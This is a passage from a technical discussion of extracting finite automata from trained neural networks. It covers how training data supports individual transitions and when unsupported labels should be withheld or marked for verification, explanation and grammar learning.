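| waiting | 1 | start | 16 | 01, 011 |
| start | 1 | dead | 0 | 1, 11 |
| waiting | 0 | dead | 0 | 00, 001 |
| dead | 0 | dead | 0 | 10, 101 |
| dead | 1 | dead | 0 | 11, 111 |

Training uses two of the six transitions. The other four, which are all the transitions into or within the dead state, depend entirely on off-distribution labels. A diagram could show the first two as solid arrows and the other four as dashed arrows.

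The second row shows that a count alone can overstate the support. Training uses the transition from waiting to start 16 times per string, but L* identified its destination partly from the label for 011, which training never covered. If the network had accepted 011 and still rejected 1, L* would have sent 01 to a new state instead of back to the start. Training supports the label of 01 and the alternation that follows, but not the claim that 01 and the empty string are equivalent for every suffix.

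Marks for single transitions can also mislead when we apply them to whole strings. A string's label should get a solid mark only if every transition on its path has one. For example, the two-state automaton that accepts the empty string and every string ending in 1 takes four transitions on 1101. The last two are well supported, because training uses them in every 01, but the first two are not, so the label for 1101 is no better supported than they are.

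Knowing that training used a transition is not always enough. Accepted strings use all four transitions of the Parity automaton, yet the transformers trained on them failed on strings of 100 symbols. Each transition's mark should therefore include the range of lengths of the training strings that used it. A transition may also have a high count even when the training strings vary very little. The language (01)* has only one accepted string of 32 symbols, so 10,000 copies of it use each supported transition 160,000 times.

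Finally, a training string can use a transition without providing a label for the state it leads to. This happens when a network learns only from the labels of complete strings, as Weiss and colleagues' email network did. For such networks, we should count the labelled strings that end in each state separately from the transitions the strings use.

### When to answer, withhold or mark

Withholding labels is dangerous when the automaton is used to verify what the network will do with any input it might receive. A user or attacker can enter an off-distribution string as easily as any other, and the network will act on the withheld label. In the two-state automata above, the label for the string 1 depends on how the solver filled a blank, and 11 is accepted even if the network rejects it. A verifier using these automata could miss a real error or report one that doesn't exist.

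Weiss and colleagues present the discovery of misclassified strings as a strength of extraction. Withholding the network's labels for strings that cannot begin a valid address would have hidden the errors they found in their email network.

Adriaensen and Maene found a similar danger in a common way of scoring networks. In *character prediction*, a network predicts which symbols may come next, and *sequence accuracy* counts a string as rejected as soon as the network has ruled out one of its symbols. The score effectively withholds everything the network predicts after that, so a network that has learned a different language can pass. For example, the two-state automaton for a marker on a row of two squares, with suitable labels, gets a perfect score on (01)* although it has no dead state.

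Withholding is safe for verification only if something, such as a filter, keeps the withheld strings from reaching the network. Software sometimes provides this kind of guarantee. Laumen and colleagues describe an online store that crashes when a customer removes an item after adding it twice. An automaton that accepts exactly the inputs leading to the crash needs 20 states, many of them for unrelated matters such as logging in and out. When the teacher could leave invalid inputs open, the learner found a much smaller automaton that described the bug.

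That example also shows why withholding is appealing when the goal is explanation, since a reader who wants to know how a network handles ordinary inputs may not want dozens of states for inputs that never occur. But the solver's choices can look like something the network learned. Laumen and colleagues point out that one can set the solver to maximize self-transitions, which may make the automaton easier to read. For (01)*, this would select the automaton that accepts the empty string and every string ending in 1, and its two free transitions would reflect a preference for readable diagrams.

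When the automaton is meant to explain the network, it is better to leave unsupported transitions blank or to keep the network's labels and mark them, for example with dashed arrows. A plain automaton with a dead state suggests that the network learned from its training data that 11 is forbidden. Dashed arrows still show that the network rejects 11, without implying that training taught it to. If unreliable labels have already made the automaton too large to read, dashed arrows won't make it smaller, and withholding some labels may be the only way to get a readable result.

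The strongest reason to withhold labels comes from grammar learning, where a wrong label is worse than none for someone trying to recover the target grammar. In da Silva and Yovine's bracket experiment, using the transformer's own labels for ill-formed strings expanded the tree automaton from two states to 53. If those strings had been marked "don't know", the smallest consistent automaton would have had at most two states, because the two-state automaton already agreed with the transformer on well-formed strings.

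But withholding answers cannot supply a missing dead state, so the grammar learner needs another source of information, preferably rejected training strings. Without them, the learner can assume that any beginning the training data rules out leads to rejection. For (01)*, this gives the target exactly, provided that the learner identifies the impossible beginnings correctly and does not treat every string longer than 32 symbols as an impossible beginning. The accepted strings give no reason to prefer this assumption to its opposite, that every string with an impossible beginning is accepted. The opposite assumption also gives a three-state automaton, but replaces the dead state with an accepting state that no input can leave.

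Assuming a fixed answer can also make learning harder. In an experiment on checking software systems, Stan and colleagues compared a teacher that could leave labels open with teachers that always answered "reject" or always answered "accept" in those cases. The first teacher could also report that accepting one string would require accepting another. Their algorithm solved 23 of 28 problems with that teacher, compared with 17 and 18 with the fixed answers. Any suitable automaton was good enough in this experiment, but a fixed answer forces the learner towards one particular language, and there may be no finite automaton that recognizes it. Someone looking for the rule behind a training set has less freedom, because only one of the automata that fit the data is right.
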